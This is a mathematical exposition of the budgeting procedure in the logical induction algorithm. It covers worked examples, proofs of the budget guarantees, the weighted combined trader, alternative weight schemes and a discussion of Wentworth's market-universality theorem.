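The scale depends on both the loss and the money left in each world, so the world with the largest loss doesn't always set it. Suppose the trader has $10 left in Alice's world, where the trade would lose $30, and $40 left in Bob's, where it would lose $50. The ratios of money left to loss are 10/30 and 40/50. Alice's world has the lower ratio, so it sets the scale even though the trade loses less there.

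The division in step 2 is safe because M(W) is always positive. The deductive process only adds sentences, so any world that is plausible today was also plausible yesterday. If the original had been at −b or lower in that world yesterday, step 1 would have stopped the copy. Step 1 therefore has to apply at −b as well as below it. In Fletcher's summary of the procedure, step 1 stops a trader only below −b, so a trader at exactly −b would have no money left, and the next day's scale could require dividing by zero.

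### An example with a budget of $3

Let the budget b be $3. On day 1 the original trader buys 4 shares of φ at 50 cents each, for $2. Its net worth is then −$2 if φ is false and +$2 if φ is true. The possible $2 loss is within the budget, so its budgeted copy also buys 4 shares.

On day 2 the original orders 10 shares of another sentence, ψ, at whatever price p the market sets. The process has released nothing about φ or ψ, so there are four cases to check. At a price of 20 cents they look like this:

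| World | Net worth after day 1 | Money left | Loss on the full order | Value for this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ false, ψ false | −$2 | $1 | $2 | 1/2 |
| φ true, ψ false | +$2 | $5 | $2 | 1 |
| φ false, ψ true | −$2 | $1 | −$8 | 1 |
| φ true, ψ true | +$2 | $5 | −$8 | 1 |

The smallest value is 1/2, so the copy buys 5 shares instead of 10. It has now spent $3 and holds

−3 + 4φ + 5ψ.

If both sentences are false, it is down exactly $3. The original has spent $4 and would be down $4.

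On day 3, step 1 applies because the original was at −$4 in a plausible world on day 2, so the copy makes no trades that day or later. In their notes, IssaRice asks whether step 1 ever takes effect and suggests that it is only there so that the procedure is defined in every case. It does take effect here, because it depends on the original's record, and the original fell below −$3 even though the copy never does.

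After it stops trading, the copy keeps its 4 shares of φ and 5 of ψ. If the process later releases both sentences, those shares are worth $9 and the copy is up $6. The original, with its larger order, has recovered to a $10 gain and can go on trading, but the copy remains stopped.

With a budget of $5, the copy would have made the full purchase on day 2, because it would have had $3 left in the worst world, enough to cover the possible loss of $2. It would also have kept trading on day 3, because the original's lowest net worth is −$4. With a budget of $3, the copy would still have made the full purchase if the process had released φ by day 2. The worlds where φ is false would then no longer be plausible, and the copy would have $5 left in every remaining world.

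Suppose instead that the original sells 10 shares of ψ at 20 cents on day 2. The seller receives $2 but owes $10 if ψ is true, for a loss of $8. With $1 left in the worst world, the scale is 1/8, and the copy sells only 1.25 shares.

### Hedges pass in full

The rule compares losses with the money left in each world separately, so it accounts for trades that offset each other. Suppose that at the start of day 2, with a budget of $3 and 4 shares of φ, the original orders 10 shares of "not φ" at 45 cents instead of 10 shares of ψ. The order costs $4.50, and the copy has only $1 left in its worst world, where φ is false. In that world, however, the new shares pay $10, a gain of $5.50. They lose their whole cost only if φ is true, and then the copy has $5 left to cover it. The procedure therefore leaves the order unchanged. Afterwards the copy is down $2.50 if φ is true and up $3.50 if φ is false.

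A rule that compared the order's cost with the least money left would have cut the order to less than a quarter of its size, even though the purchase ensures that the trader can't lose money if φ is false.

The procedure also scales all of a day's orders by the same factor. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys 100 shares of φ and 100 of "not φ", each at 45 cents. It pays $90 for shares worth $100 in every plausible world, a gain of $10, so the trade needs no scaling. If each order were limited separately, each would count as a possible loss of $45 and both would be cut. When a trade does need cutting, using the same factor keeps its orders in proportion, so two orders whose payouts cancel still cancel.

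### Why the scale has to depend on today's prices

The worked example assumed a price of 20 cents for ψ. But the price-setter chooses the day's prices only after it has the whole strategy, so the budgeting procedure must supply a scale for every price the market might set.

In the example, the worst world leaves $1 and the full order would lose 10p dollars there. The copy's order for ψ is therefore

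10 / max(1, 10p) shares.

| Price of ψ | Shares the copy buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 10 | $0.50 |
| $0.10 | 10 | $1 |
| $0.20 | 5 | $1 |
| $0.50 | 2 | $1 |
| $1.00 | 1 | $1 |

The copy can afford the full order at prices up to 10 cents a share. Above that, it spends its last dollar on as many shares as it can buy, so the order shrinks gradually as the price rises, with no jump at 10 cents.

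A simpler rule would cancel any order that the trader can't afford. The copy would then buy 10 shares at 10 cents or less and none at any higher price. Suppose another trader sells 5 shares of ψ at every price, and we add the two orders without weights. At 10 cents or less, the total is a purchase of 5 shares, which gains at least $4.50 if ψ is true. Above 10 cents, the total is a sale of 5 shares, which gains more than 50 cents if ψ is false. The price-setter has to keep the possible gain on day 2 to 25 cents or less, but no price does that.

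With the scale, the two orders balance at 20 cents, where the copy buys the 5 shares that the other trader sells. The total trade is zero and nobody can gain from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also have to show that the copy's strategy uses only the operations they allow. The money left in each world is a known positive number, because it depends on past prices, which the market has already set. The loss in each world comes from today's prices by addition and multiplication. Computing the scale then takes the maximum of two quantities, a division by a number that is at least 1, and the minimum of a finite list. We can get minimums from maximums, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). So the copy is a trader in the same sense as the original, and the price-setter can set prices against it.

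An all-or-nothing cut-off can work if it doesn't depend on today's prices. A post on *bounded oracle induction*, a variant of logical induction in which no trader can lose more than $1 a day, describes one. The algorithm drops a trader's orders once the trader's net worth in some plausible world has fallen below −b + 1. The extra dollar covers any loss on the trader's next trade, so the algorithm only has to check past days. Traders in original logical induction may place orders of any size, so no fixed reserve would be enough.

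### A trader that stays above −b keeps all its trades

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about budgeted copies of any trader, under any sequence of prices. They call these facts the properties of Budgeter.

The first guarantee is that if a trader's net worth on every day through day n is above −b in every world plausible at the time, then its budgeted copy makes the same trade as the original on day n.

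The proof takes one step. No earlier day had a net worth of −b or lower, so step 1 doesn't apply. Now take any world W that is plausible today. The original's net worth in W after today's trade is its net worth yesterday minus today's loss, and by assumption this is above −b:

net worth yesterday − L(W) > −b.

Adding b and L(W) to both sides gives

M(W) > L(W).

In every plausible world W, the money left exceeds the loss, so the ratio L(W)/M(W) is below 1 and the value for W is 1. The smallest value is therefore 1, and the trade goes through in full.

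The condition applies to net worth at the prices the market actually sets. In the worked example with a budget of $5, the copy buys all 10 shares of ψ at 20 cents. At 50 cents, the 10 shares would cost $5, but only $3 of the budget is left in the worst world, so the copy would buy 6 shares. The copy's strategy therefore differs from the original's, but the two make the same trades on every day that the original's net worth stays above −b.

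The scale can be less than 1 on at most one day. If the scale is below 1, the loss in some plausible world exceeds the money left, so the original's value falls below −b that day. Step 1 stops the copy from the next day on.

### No copy falls below −b

Second, the copy's net worth is at least −b on every day, in every world plausible that day.

If the original never reaches −b, the copy makes all the same trades and never reaches −b either. Otherwise, the breach day is the first day on which the original's net worth is −b or lower in some plausible world. Before that day, the copy has made the same trades as the original, so it has the same net worth, which is above −b.

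On the breach day, take any plausible world W. The copy starts the day with the same holdings as the original, so its net worth in W is M(W) − b. If the day's trade gains or breaks even in W, then so does the scaled version, and the copy stays above −b. If the trade loses, the scale is at most 1, and it is also at most M(W)/L(W), because it is the smallest value over all plausible worlds and W is one of them. So the copy loses at most

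L(W) × M(W)/L(W) = M(W).

Its net worth in W is then at least M(W) − b − M(W) = −b.

The copy never trades after the breach day, so its holdings stay fixed. Every world plausible on a later day was also plausible on the breach day, when the copy was worth at least −b in that world. The copy therefore never loses more than b in any world that is still plausible.

The paper proves this by contradiction, supposing there is a first day on which the copy falls too low. IssaRice calls that argument "a horrid thing" but then decides that a plain induction over days would amount to the same proof.

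Both versions rely on the deductive process never withdrawing a sentence. Suppose the copy with a $3 budget has bought its 4 shares of φ for $2, and the process then releases φ. The copy has $5 left in every plausible world, so on day 2 it can buy 10 shares of ψ at 50 cents. If the process could withdraw φ on day 3, a world where φ and ψ are both false would be plausible again, and the copy would be down $7 in that world, more than twice its budget. The definition of a deductive process rules this out by requiring each day's set of sentences to contain the previous day's.

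### Every exploiter has a copy that exploits

The third fact is that if a trader exploits the market, then so does its budgeted copy for some budget b.

A trader can exploit the market only if its possible losses are bounded. So for any trader that exploits the market, there is a whole number b such that its net worth stays above −b on every day and in every plausible world. A copy with a loss budget of b therefore makes all the same trades. It always has the same holdings and net worth as the original, so it exploits the market too.

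A large enough budget therefore doesn't affect an exploiter. The procedure interferes only from the day a trader reaches −b, and every exploiter has some level of loss that it never reaches. Its profits may come arbitrarily late and grow arbitrarily slowly, because the procedure sets no time limit.

The budget has to be larger than the trader's worst possible loss, not just equal to it. The trader who buys 10 shares of φ at 40 cents on every odd day and sells them at 60 cents on every even day is never down by more than $4. Three budgets give three different results:

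| Budget | Day 1 | From day 2 on | Does the copy exploit the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | buys 7.5 shares for $3 | no trades | no |
| $4 | buys 10 shares for $4 | no trades | no |
| $5 | buys 10 shares for $4 | makes every trade | yes |

With a $4 budget, the copy can afford the whole purchase. But the original is then at exactly −$4 in the world where φ is false, so the copy can't make the sale on day 2 that would have put it $2 ahead. With a $5 budget, the copy can keep trading forever.

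Whole-number budgets are enough. For example, a $5 budget is enough for a trader whose worst loss is $4.37, and IssaRice points out that the construction only needs to be able to raise the budget without limit. No single budget b is enough for every exploiter, and it may be impossible to tell from a trader's program how much it will have to risk, so choosing b needs a separate solution.

Conversely, a copy exploits the market only if its original does. A copy that has stopped holds a fixed number of shares worth at most $1 each, so its possible winnings are limited and it doesn't exploit the market. A copy that exploits the market must therefore never have stopped. This means its original never reached −b and made all the same trades, so the original exploits the market too. So a trader whose possible losses have no limit has no copy that exploits the market, whatever the budget. For example,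 the escalating trader with a budget of $100 buys 305 of the 1,000 shares it orders on day 5 and then stops for good.

### Unsettled bets count at their worst

The procedure ignores how likely a loss is. Suppose a trader buys one share of a new sentence every day at 50 cents. If the process has released nothing about any of them, the trader is down n/2 dollars after n days in the plausible world where all of them are false. With a budget of b dollars, the copy is down b dollars in that world on day 2b and stops trading.

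The copy stops buying even if every sentence is true. With a budget of $10, it makes 20 purchases. If the process eventually releases all 20 sentences, the copy ends up $10 ahead, whereas the original would have made $500 over 1,000 days.

The procedure treats a world in which all 20 sentences are false like any other, even though the chance of that would be about one in a million if the sentences were fair coin tosses. The limit must hold in every plausible world, and the procedure uses no probabilities apart from the prices in the trades themselves. Ignoring unlikely worlds would require some source of probabilities, and in logical induction the market is supposed to provide those.

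The procedure also doesn't count paper profits. If a trader buys 4 shares of φ at 50 cents and the price rises to 90 cents, its net worth in the world where φ is false is still −$2. The higher price gives the trader no more money to trade with until it sells. If it sells all 4 shares at 90 cents, it has gained $1.60 in every world, and a trader with a budget of $3 then has $4.60 left.

How long a trader can keep trading depends on how quickly its bets settle. Suppose the trader who buys a new sentence every day at 50 cents buys only true sentences, but the process takes some time to release each one.

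- If each release comes one day after the purchase, the trader is down 50 cents on day 1 and never goes lower. A budget of $1 leaves it alone.
- If each release comes 10 days after the purchase, the trader has 10 open bets by day 10 and is down $5. From then on one bet settles for each new one it makes. It needs a budget of $6.
- If the process releases the sentence from day i on day 3i, about two thirds of the bets are always open. On day 14, 4 purchases have settled for a gain of $2 and 10 are open with a possible loss of $5. The trader is at −$3, and it falls by about another dollar every six days. No budget is large enough.

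In the last case the trader makes money on every bet but, like the earlier trader that had to wait until day 4n to sell, doesn't exploit the market. Here the budgeting procedure is no stricter than the definition of exploitation.

### How a released sentence changes a trader's budget

The budgeting procedure is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. So apart from traders who run that process themselves, proofs affect prices only by changing how much the budgeted copies can trade.

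Each release removes some plausible worlds and never adds any, so it can only raise a trader's lowest plausible net worth or leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the process releases the sentence on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has a worst plausible net worth of −$4.50 on day 9 and +$5 on day 10, so its copy with a $5 budget can keep trading forever.

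A trader who sells one share a day at the same price gains 50 cents a day in worlds where "1+1=2" is false and loses 50 cents a day in worlds where it is true. The release removes the worlds where this trader gains, but its lowest net worth doesn't change, because its worst case was always that the sentence is true. With a budget of $5, it reaches −$5 on day 10 and stops. The buyer and the seller had the same budget and the same worst-case loss on day 9, but only the buyer is still trading on day 11.

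A release has an even stronger effect on later trades. After the process releases a sentence, a share of it pays $1 in every plausible world, so buying it at any price up to $1 can't lose money. L(W) is therefore never positive, and the scale is 1. A trader with a single dollar left can buy a million shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents. Its cash falls by $900,000, but its net worth rises by $100,000 in every plausible world. The post *passing troll bridge* calls this a loophole, since the budget doesn't limit how many shares of a proven sentence a trader can buy. It doesn't weaken the three guarantees, because they concern what a trader can lose in a plausible world, and this trade can't lose anything. But a budget doesn't cap spending or the size of a trade.

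### The cost of checking every plausible world

Like the price-setter, the budgeting procedure has to check only finitely many assignments of true and false, but these must cover every sentence the trader has traded so far, not just those in today's strategy.

The program also has to find out which cases are plausible. It only needs to consider basic sentences, which can't be broken down further using "and", "or" and "not". It lists the ones that occur in anything the trader has traded or the process has released, tries every assignment of true and false to them, and keeps the assignments that make all the released sentences true.

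For example, suppose the trader has dealt in φ and ψ and the process has released "φ or ψ". Of the four truth assignments to φ and ψ, the program discards the one where both are false, because it makes the released sentence false. It then computes the trader's loss and remaining money in each of the other three.

The number of assignments doubles with each additional basic sentence. A trader who has bought one new sentence a day has 1,048,576 cases on day 20 and more than a billion on day 30. The worst case for that trader is obviously the one where every sentence is false. But released sentences can link the traded ones in complicated ways, which can make it hard to decide even whether a particular case is possible. This is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false meets a given list of "and", "or" and "not" conditions. No known method always solves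 it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

For this search, the variant in *bounded oracle induction* uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs. The budget check picks a past day and a world at random, and tests whether that world was plausible on that day and put the trader over budget. The algorithm asks the oracle whether this test has any chance of finding such a case. The oracle also decides satisfiability by answering the same kind of question. The original construction has no oracle, so a program has to carry out the search.

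The procedure has to write the scale as a formula because today's prices, which determine the worst case, are still unknown. Which world is worst may also depend on the prices, so the formula includes a separate term for each plausible world and can become exponentially long. Writing it may therefore make the budgeted copy of an efficiently computable trader take far more than polynomial time.

Writing the formula for a trader's budgeted copy can take exponentially longer than writing the trader's own. This does not affect the proof, because only the original traders have to be efficiently computable. The copies are used inside the algorithm that sets the prices, which works against any trader whose strategies a program can write down, however long the program takes. If the budget is large enough, the copy of a trader that exploits the market makes the same trades as the original.

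The traders in the proofs must be efficiently computable, so they can't in general check every plausible world. Instead, they limit their losses in cruder ways, such as capping their holdings or their spending.

The budgeting procedure also needs the market's earlier prices, so the algorithm first has to compute them by going through all these steps for every previous day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for the whole algorithm. They say the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, and that they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed.

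## Why run every trader at every budget level?

For every trader that exploits the market, some budget is large enough never to restrict its trades. But the algorithm must choose budgets before it sets any prices, and the budget a trader needs depends on prices and proofs that come later.

Suppose a trader buys one share of φ every day at any price, and the deductive process eventually outputs φ. Until then, the trader's worst possible net worth is minus everything it has spent.

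| Price of φ each day | Day the process releases φ | Worst net worth | Smallest budget that leaves the trader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 101 | −$2 | $3 |
| $0.90 | 101 | −$90 | $91 |
| $0.90 | 10,001 | −$9,000 | $9,001 |

The trader exploits the market in all three cases, because after the release it gains 98 or 10 cents a day at no risk. Its program is the same each time, so we can't choose a budget by looking at the program alone.

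No program can work out, for every sentence, how large a budget its buyer needs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and output a budget that is enough, if the sentence is a theorem, for a trader who buys one share a day at a constant 50 cents. If the output is $1,000, the deductive process must release the sentence by day 2,000 or never, because the buyer is down $1,000 after 2,000 purchases. We could then run the process for 2,000 days and see whether the sentence appears. The same method would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, and no program can decide that for arithmetic.

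Choosing a trader's budget is also circular. The price-setter chooses prices to counter the combined trader, which contains the budgeted copies, so changing a trader's budget can change the prices, and the new prices may require a different budget.

### The combined trader

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the choice by running every trader at every whole-number budget at once. The combined trader, which they call TradingFirm, makes this trade on day n:

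sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (day-n trade of trader k's copy with budget b).

The weights fall by half with each step down the list of traders and with each extra dollar of budget:

| | $1 | $2 | $3 | All budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The traders come from the earlier list of programs with polynomial time limits. IssaRice thinks the key point is that the limit depends on the day. A fixed limit of a million steps per day would exclude any trader whose strategies take longer and longer to write. Every efficiently computable trader appears in the list infinitely often, because its program is paired with infinitely many polynomials that give it enough time.

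The buyer in the earlier example needs a $91 budget, so its copies with budgets of $1 to $90 all stop before the process releases φ, while the copies with larger budgets trade forever. Those larger copies together have only 2⁻⁹⁰ of the buyer's total weight. That is enough for the proof, because the fraction stays the same while the winnings grow without limit.

### Making the sum finite

The formula has infinitely many terms, but the price-setter needs a strategy that a program can write down. Late entry limits trading on day n to traders 1 to n, but each still has infinitely many budgeted copies.

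To deal with these, the algorithm computes a whole number Cₙ that is larger than the total size of any active trader's trades through day n, counting both shares and cash, whatever prices the market sets. It finds Cₙ by working through the formulas in the strategies. For example, a price is at most 1, and the bound on a product is the product of the bounds on its parts. If a trader orders 10 × (1 − price of φ) shares, this method might give a bound of 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 shares. The order can never exceed 10 shares, but a loose bound is good enough.

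A trader whose trades add up to less than Cₙ can't be down Cₙ dollars in any world. So every copy with a budget above Cₙ makes exactly the same trade as the original, at every possible price. The weights of those copies add up to

2^(−Cₙ−1) + 2^(−Cₙ−2) + … = 2^(−Cₙ),

and the algorithm can replace all of them with the original trade at that weight. If Cₙ is 3, trader k's part of the sum is

2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 × $1 copy + 1/4 × $2 copy + 1/8 × $3 copy + 1/8 × original).

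On day n the whole sum has n × (Cₙ + 1) terms. This can be very large, because a trader can order 10¹⁰²⁴ shares in a few lines, and Cₙ must then be larger than 10¹⁰²⁴. The theorem requires only that the sum be finite and computable.

Garrabrant and colleagues first delete trader k's trades before day k and then apply the budget to what remains. The order matters because a budget applied first would count winnings from the deleted trades. For example, if trader 50 would have won $1,000,000 in its first 49 days, its copy with a $1 budget could lose $1,000,001 from day 50 on. The combined trader would bear those losses without having received the early winnings.

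*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the construction to predicting a sequence of observations, but it applies the budgets first and then deletes the trades each trader makes before joining the market. With this order, bounding the total loss seems to require a further assumption, that the weighted winnings from those early trades are also limited. The original construction avoids this problem by deleting the early trades first.

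### The combined trader can lose at most $2

A copy with budget b never falls below −b in any plausible world. So for a single trader, the weighted losses of all its copies can add up to at most

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/16 + … dollars.

To add this up, take one 1/2, two 1/4s, three 1/8s and so on, and arrange them in rows:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2

1/8 + … = 1/4

The maximum losses in the rows add up to $2 for each trader. The traders' own weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, so the combined trader can never be down more than $2 in a plausible world, however many traders have joined.

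This is the constant that the plain sum lacked. Suppose trader k exploits the market. Then so does some budgeted copy of its late-starting version, say the one with budget b. Since everything else in the sum can lose at most $2,

net worth of the combined trader ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (net worth of that copy) − 2.

If trader k exploited the market, the combined trader would too, but the price-setter prevents that by keeping the combined trader's net worth below $1 in every world. So trader k can't exploit the market, and because this holds for every k, the prices form a logical inductor.

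The same inequality limits what any copy can win. Since the left side is below $1, the copy's net worth is always below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is $98,304 for trader 10 with a $5 budget. We can calculate this limit for a given budget, but we generally can't calculate the budget a given trader needs, so we can't say in advance how much the trader itself might win.

### The buyer and the seller with budgets

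In the earlier example, trader 1 buys one share of the proven sentence "1+1=2" every day and trader 2 sells four. If we run every trader at every budget level, we can work out the exact prices by hand.

On day 1 only the buyer trades. It has no opposition, so the price is $1 and it gains nothing.

On day 2 the seller joins. The buyer can't lose money on a proven sentence, so all its copies trade in full and their weighted order is 1/2 of a share. At price p, the seller's full order of four shares loses 4 × (1 − p) dollars. A copy that can't afford this sells b / (1 − p) shares, which costs it exactly b. If p is below 1/4, the copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 can't afford the full order. Purchases and sales then balance when

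1/2 = 1/4 × [(1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3) / (1 − p) + 1/8 × 4].

The solution is p = 1/12, or about 8 cents. At that price the seller's copies trade as follows:

| Seller's budget | Weight | Shares sold | Loss | Weighted shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | 1.09 | $1 | 0.136 |
| $2 | 1/16 | 2.18 | $2 | 0.136 |
| $3 | 1/32 | 3.27 | $3 | 0.102 |
| $4 or more | 1/32 in total | 4 | $3.67 | 0.125 |

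The weighted sales come to half a share, which matches the buyer's order. The buyer gains 11/12 of a dollar that day.

From day 3 on, the copies with budgets up to $3 no longer trade, because the original seller has lost $3.67. The remaining copies have a total weight of 1/32 and sell at most four shares each, so their weighted order is at most 1/8 of a share. The buyer's order of 1/2 is larger at every price, so the price goes to $1 and stays there. The buyer pays full value for every share, so its total gain remains 11/12 of a dollar, whereas it gained a dollar a day with the plain sum.

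The remaining copies keep selling four shares a day, but at $1 a share they lose nothing and never run out of money.

A more aggressive seller couldn't do much better. Whatever the seller orders, its copies can lose at most 1/4 × $2 = 50 cents after weighting. At the exact prices the combined trader never gains, so half of the buyer's winnings is at most 50 cents, and the buyer wins at most $1. The price-setter only approximates those prices, so the combined trader can gain a total of less than $1. Half of the buyer's winnings is then less than $1 + 50 cents = $1.50, so the buyer wins less than $3.

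### Which weights work?

The proof doesn't depend on halving the weight with each extra dollar of budget. Kosoy proves a general version with any positive weights w(b) for which

1 × w(1) + 2 × w(2) + 3 × w(3) + …

is finite. If the weights add up to 1, this sum is the average budget of a copy drawn at random according to the weights, so the condition says that the average budget must be finite. Kosoy uses w(b) = 1/b³. Those weights limit a single trader's loss to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6, or about $1.64.

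The weights w(b) = 1/(b(b+1)(b+2)) satisfy the condition that the terms b·w(b) have a finite sum, because those terms are 1/((b+1)(b+2)) and add up to 1/2. The weights themselves add up to 1/4, so we can multiply them by 4 to get a total weight of 1, and the average budget is then $2. The weights w(b) = 1/(b(b+1)) already add up to 1, but they fail the condition, because b·w(b) is 1/(b+1) and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite.

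The difference appears when a trader keeps losing. The table gives the weighted loss of all its copies together, after the original has lost a given amount:

| Loss of the original | Weights 2⁻ᵇ | Weights 4/(b(b+1)(b+2)) | Weights 1/(b(b+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.00 | $1.82 | $2.93 |
| $1,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $7.49 |
| $1,000,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $14.39 |

With the weights in the last column, the loss grows slowly but without limit, and a seller's orders can then let a buyer exploit the market. Let the buyer be trader 1 as before, and let trader 2 sell 10ⁿ shares of "1+1=2" on day n. On day 2 it sells 100 shares, the price goes to 0, and it loses $100, so its copies with budgets up to $100 stop. On day 3 it orders 1,000 shares. The copies with larger budgets still sell a weighted total of 0.60 of a share at price 0, which is more than the buyer's 0.50, so the price is 0 again.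 On day 4 they sell 0.58 of a share, and the same calculation shows that they never sell less than 0.57. The price stays at 0 and the buyer gets a free share every day, so it exploits the market, which shows that the condition on the weights cannot simply be dropped.

Halving the weights at each budget level works, but weights that fall more slowly let the market respond much sooner to traders that need large budgets. With halving, the buyer that needs a $91 budget has only 2⁻⁹⁰ of its weight on copies that keep trading. If the weight for budget b is 4/(b(b+1)(b+2)) instead, that fraction is 1/4186, and the combined trader's losses still can't exceed $2.

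### Mixing budgets is mixing bet sizes

Another way to understand the mixture is to compare a copy of trader T with a budget of b to a copy of trader T/b with a budget of $1. T/b is the trader that divides all of T's orders by b.

- T/b reaches −$1 exactly when T reaches −b, so both copies stop on the same day.
- Today's loss for T/b in any world is L/b, where L is T's loss. The money it has left is 1 + V/b, where V is T's net worth before the trade, and this equals (b + V)/b. The ratio of loss to money left is L/(b + V), the same as for T.

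The budgeting procedure therefore scales both orders by the same factor, and

copy of T with budget b = b × (copy of T/b with budget $1).

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $3 orders 10 shares at 40 cents each. The order would cost $4, so the trader gets only 7.5 shares. A copy that orders a third as much orders 3.33 shares, which would cost $1.33. With a budget of $1, the copy can afford 2.5 shares, a third of what the original buys.

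Running T at every budget is the same as giving a $1 budget to each of T, T/2, T/3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 2/4, 3/8, 4/16 and so on. The weights add up to 2, so T's copies can lose at most $2 in total. If T bets too much for a $1 budget, the mixture includes a smaller version of T that doesn't.

### Would one budget level be enough?

If T is efficiently computable, so is T/b, which divides each of T's orders by b, so T/b is already on the list as a separate trader. If T exploits the market and its net worth stays above −b, then T/b also exploits the market and its net worth stays above −$1. The sum over budgets therefore seems unnecessary, and every trader on the list could have a budget of $1.

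This would work if every trader could start on day 1. But the trader in position j can't trade before day j, so it misses any winnings from earlier days. Those winnings may have kept its net worth above −$1.

Suppose T gains a sure $1 every day. From time to time it also stakes everything it has won on an unsettled sentence, then sells its shares for the same price the next day. T's net worth never falls below zero, even in the worst case, and it grows without limit, so T exploits the market. Let T/c be the trader that makes T's trades at 1/c of the size, and suppose it is in position 100c on the list, for every c. T/c misses about 100c days of winnings, worth about $100 at its scale. When T next stakes all its winnings, T/c stakes about $100 more than it has won. Its worst-case net worth falls to about −$100, and a copy with a $1 budget stops trading. Making c larger doesn't help, because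 T/c is then further down the list and misses more days. If the mixture includes every budget level, the copy of T/c with a $101 budget can keep trading.

A single budget level also seems to work, but it requires a more complicated trader. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own text, and the list is computable, so the trader can search the list for its own position. It can wait until that position has come up, then start copying T at a scale small enough that the early winnings it missed are worth less than $1. It loses nothing by joining late, because it wouldn't have traded earlier anyway, and a $1 budget is enough.

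The market in *Market Logic I* also has a single budget level. Its nth trader arrives on day n with a fixed stake, and the total money in the economy never exceeds $1. Garrabrant and colleagues don't need a trader that knows its own position, because late entry changes a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount. The mixture includes a copy of the trader at every budget, so some copy has enough to cover that amount.

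## How far can one well-funded trader steer prices?

A budget limits how much a trader can lose, but not how far it can move a price while it still has money. Suppose that after weighting, a trader's copies order a thousandth of a share of φ at any price, and nobody sells. If φ is true, the purchase gains 0.001 × (1 − price), and on day n the price-setter must keep that gain to 2⁻ⁿ or less. The price on day 20 is therefore at least 99.9 cents, although the order costs only about a tenth of a cent.

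Prediction markets often instead use an automated market maker, which sells shares at a price that rises as people buy, so a small budget can move the price only a little. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) examines when two traders with the same beliefs and budgets of B and B′ move the price exactly as far as one trader with B + B′. For suitable sets of securities, they do under a generalization of the widely used logarithmic pricing rule, but not under the quadratic one.

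In logical induction, only other traders' orders hold a price back. Suppose a buyer and a seller with equal weights both order far more of an unsettled sentence than they can afford. If the buyer has A dollars left and the seller has B, the budgeting procedure cuts their orders at price p to A/p and B/(1 − p) shares. These balance when

p = A / (A + B).

If one copy has $90 and the other has $10, the price is 90 cents and they trade 100 shares. Each has then staked all its money, so both stop trading the next day. To hold a price for longer, a trader has to spend its money more slowly.

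How long a trader can hold a price at the wrong level depends on how much others trade against it. Suppose the deductive process has released "1+1=2", a buyer orders one share a day at any price, and a seller with $1,000 keeps the price at 50 cents by matching the order. The seller loses 50 cents a day and lasts 2,000 days. If the buyer instead orders n shares on day n, the seller can't cover the order on day 63. The buyer needs almost no budget because the sentence is already proven.

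### Wentworth's theorem

John Wentworth turned this reasoning into a general result in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*. The 2016 logical induction paper shows that one particular market of traders produces a logical inductor. Wentworth wanted to show the converse, that for any logical inductor, some market of traders could have produced it.

His basic theorem starts with a trader, T, any budget for T, and any sequence of prices that T does not exploit. There is then a second trader, M, with a finite budget, such that the orders of the budgeted copies of T and M add up to zero every day at those prices.

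The proof lets M make the opposite of every trade that T's copy makes.

1. T does not exploit the prices, so its budgeted copy doesn't either.
2. The copy's possible losses are limited by its budget. Since it doesn't exploit the prices, its possible gains must be limited too, say to G dollars.
3. M loses exactly what the copy gains, in every world, so M is never down by more than G.
4. Give M a whole-number budget larger than G. M's net worth then always stays above minus its budget, so the budgeting procedure never changes its trades.

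If T exploited the prices with a large enough budget, step 2 would fail. For example, if T bought a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, M would use up any budget b on day 2b, and the prices would stop clearing.

The proof is sound for one trader, but M must bet against T's budgeted copy rather than T itself. The trader that buys a new unsettled sentence every day at 50 cents doesn't exploit the market, but its possible gains have no limit, so someone taking the other side of all its trades could lose an unlimited amount. Its copy with a $10 budget can gain at most $10, so an $11 budget is enough for M.

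### Does the proof work for all traders at once?

Wentworth extends the theorem to every efficiently computable trader by letting M oppose the sum of all their budgeted copies. He argues that the sum's possible gains are limited because no trader exploits the prices, and that this holds even for infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite.

This step is valid for finitely many traders, because a finite sum of bounds is itself a bound, but it can fail for infinitely many. Suppose trader k makes 4ᵏ dollars without risk on day k and never trades again. No trader exploits the market, since each one's winnings are bounded. But if trader k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the weighted sum gains 2ᵏ dollars on day k, so M's losses grow without bound, even though the traders' total budget can be as small as we like.

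We can repair the argument by choosing the weights after the prices are known. Let G be the most that trader k's copy with budget b could ever gain at those prices, and give the copy the weight

2^(−k−b) / (1 + G).

All the weighted gains then add up to less than $1, and the weighted losses to no more than $2, so a $1 budget is enough for M. Wentworth leaves the choice of budgets and weights open, so this fits his theorem. But G depends on the whole future of the market, and there may be no program that computes it. The repair shows that a market with M in it exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could run that market.

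The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues needs no repair. Its price-setter already keeps the combined trader's gains below $1 in every world, so an M that takes the other side of the combined trader's trades can do so forever with a budget of $1.

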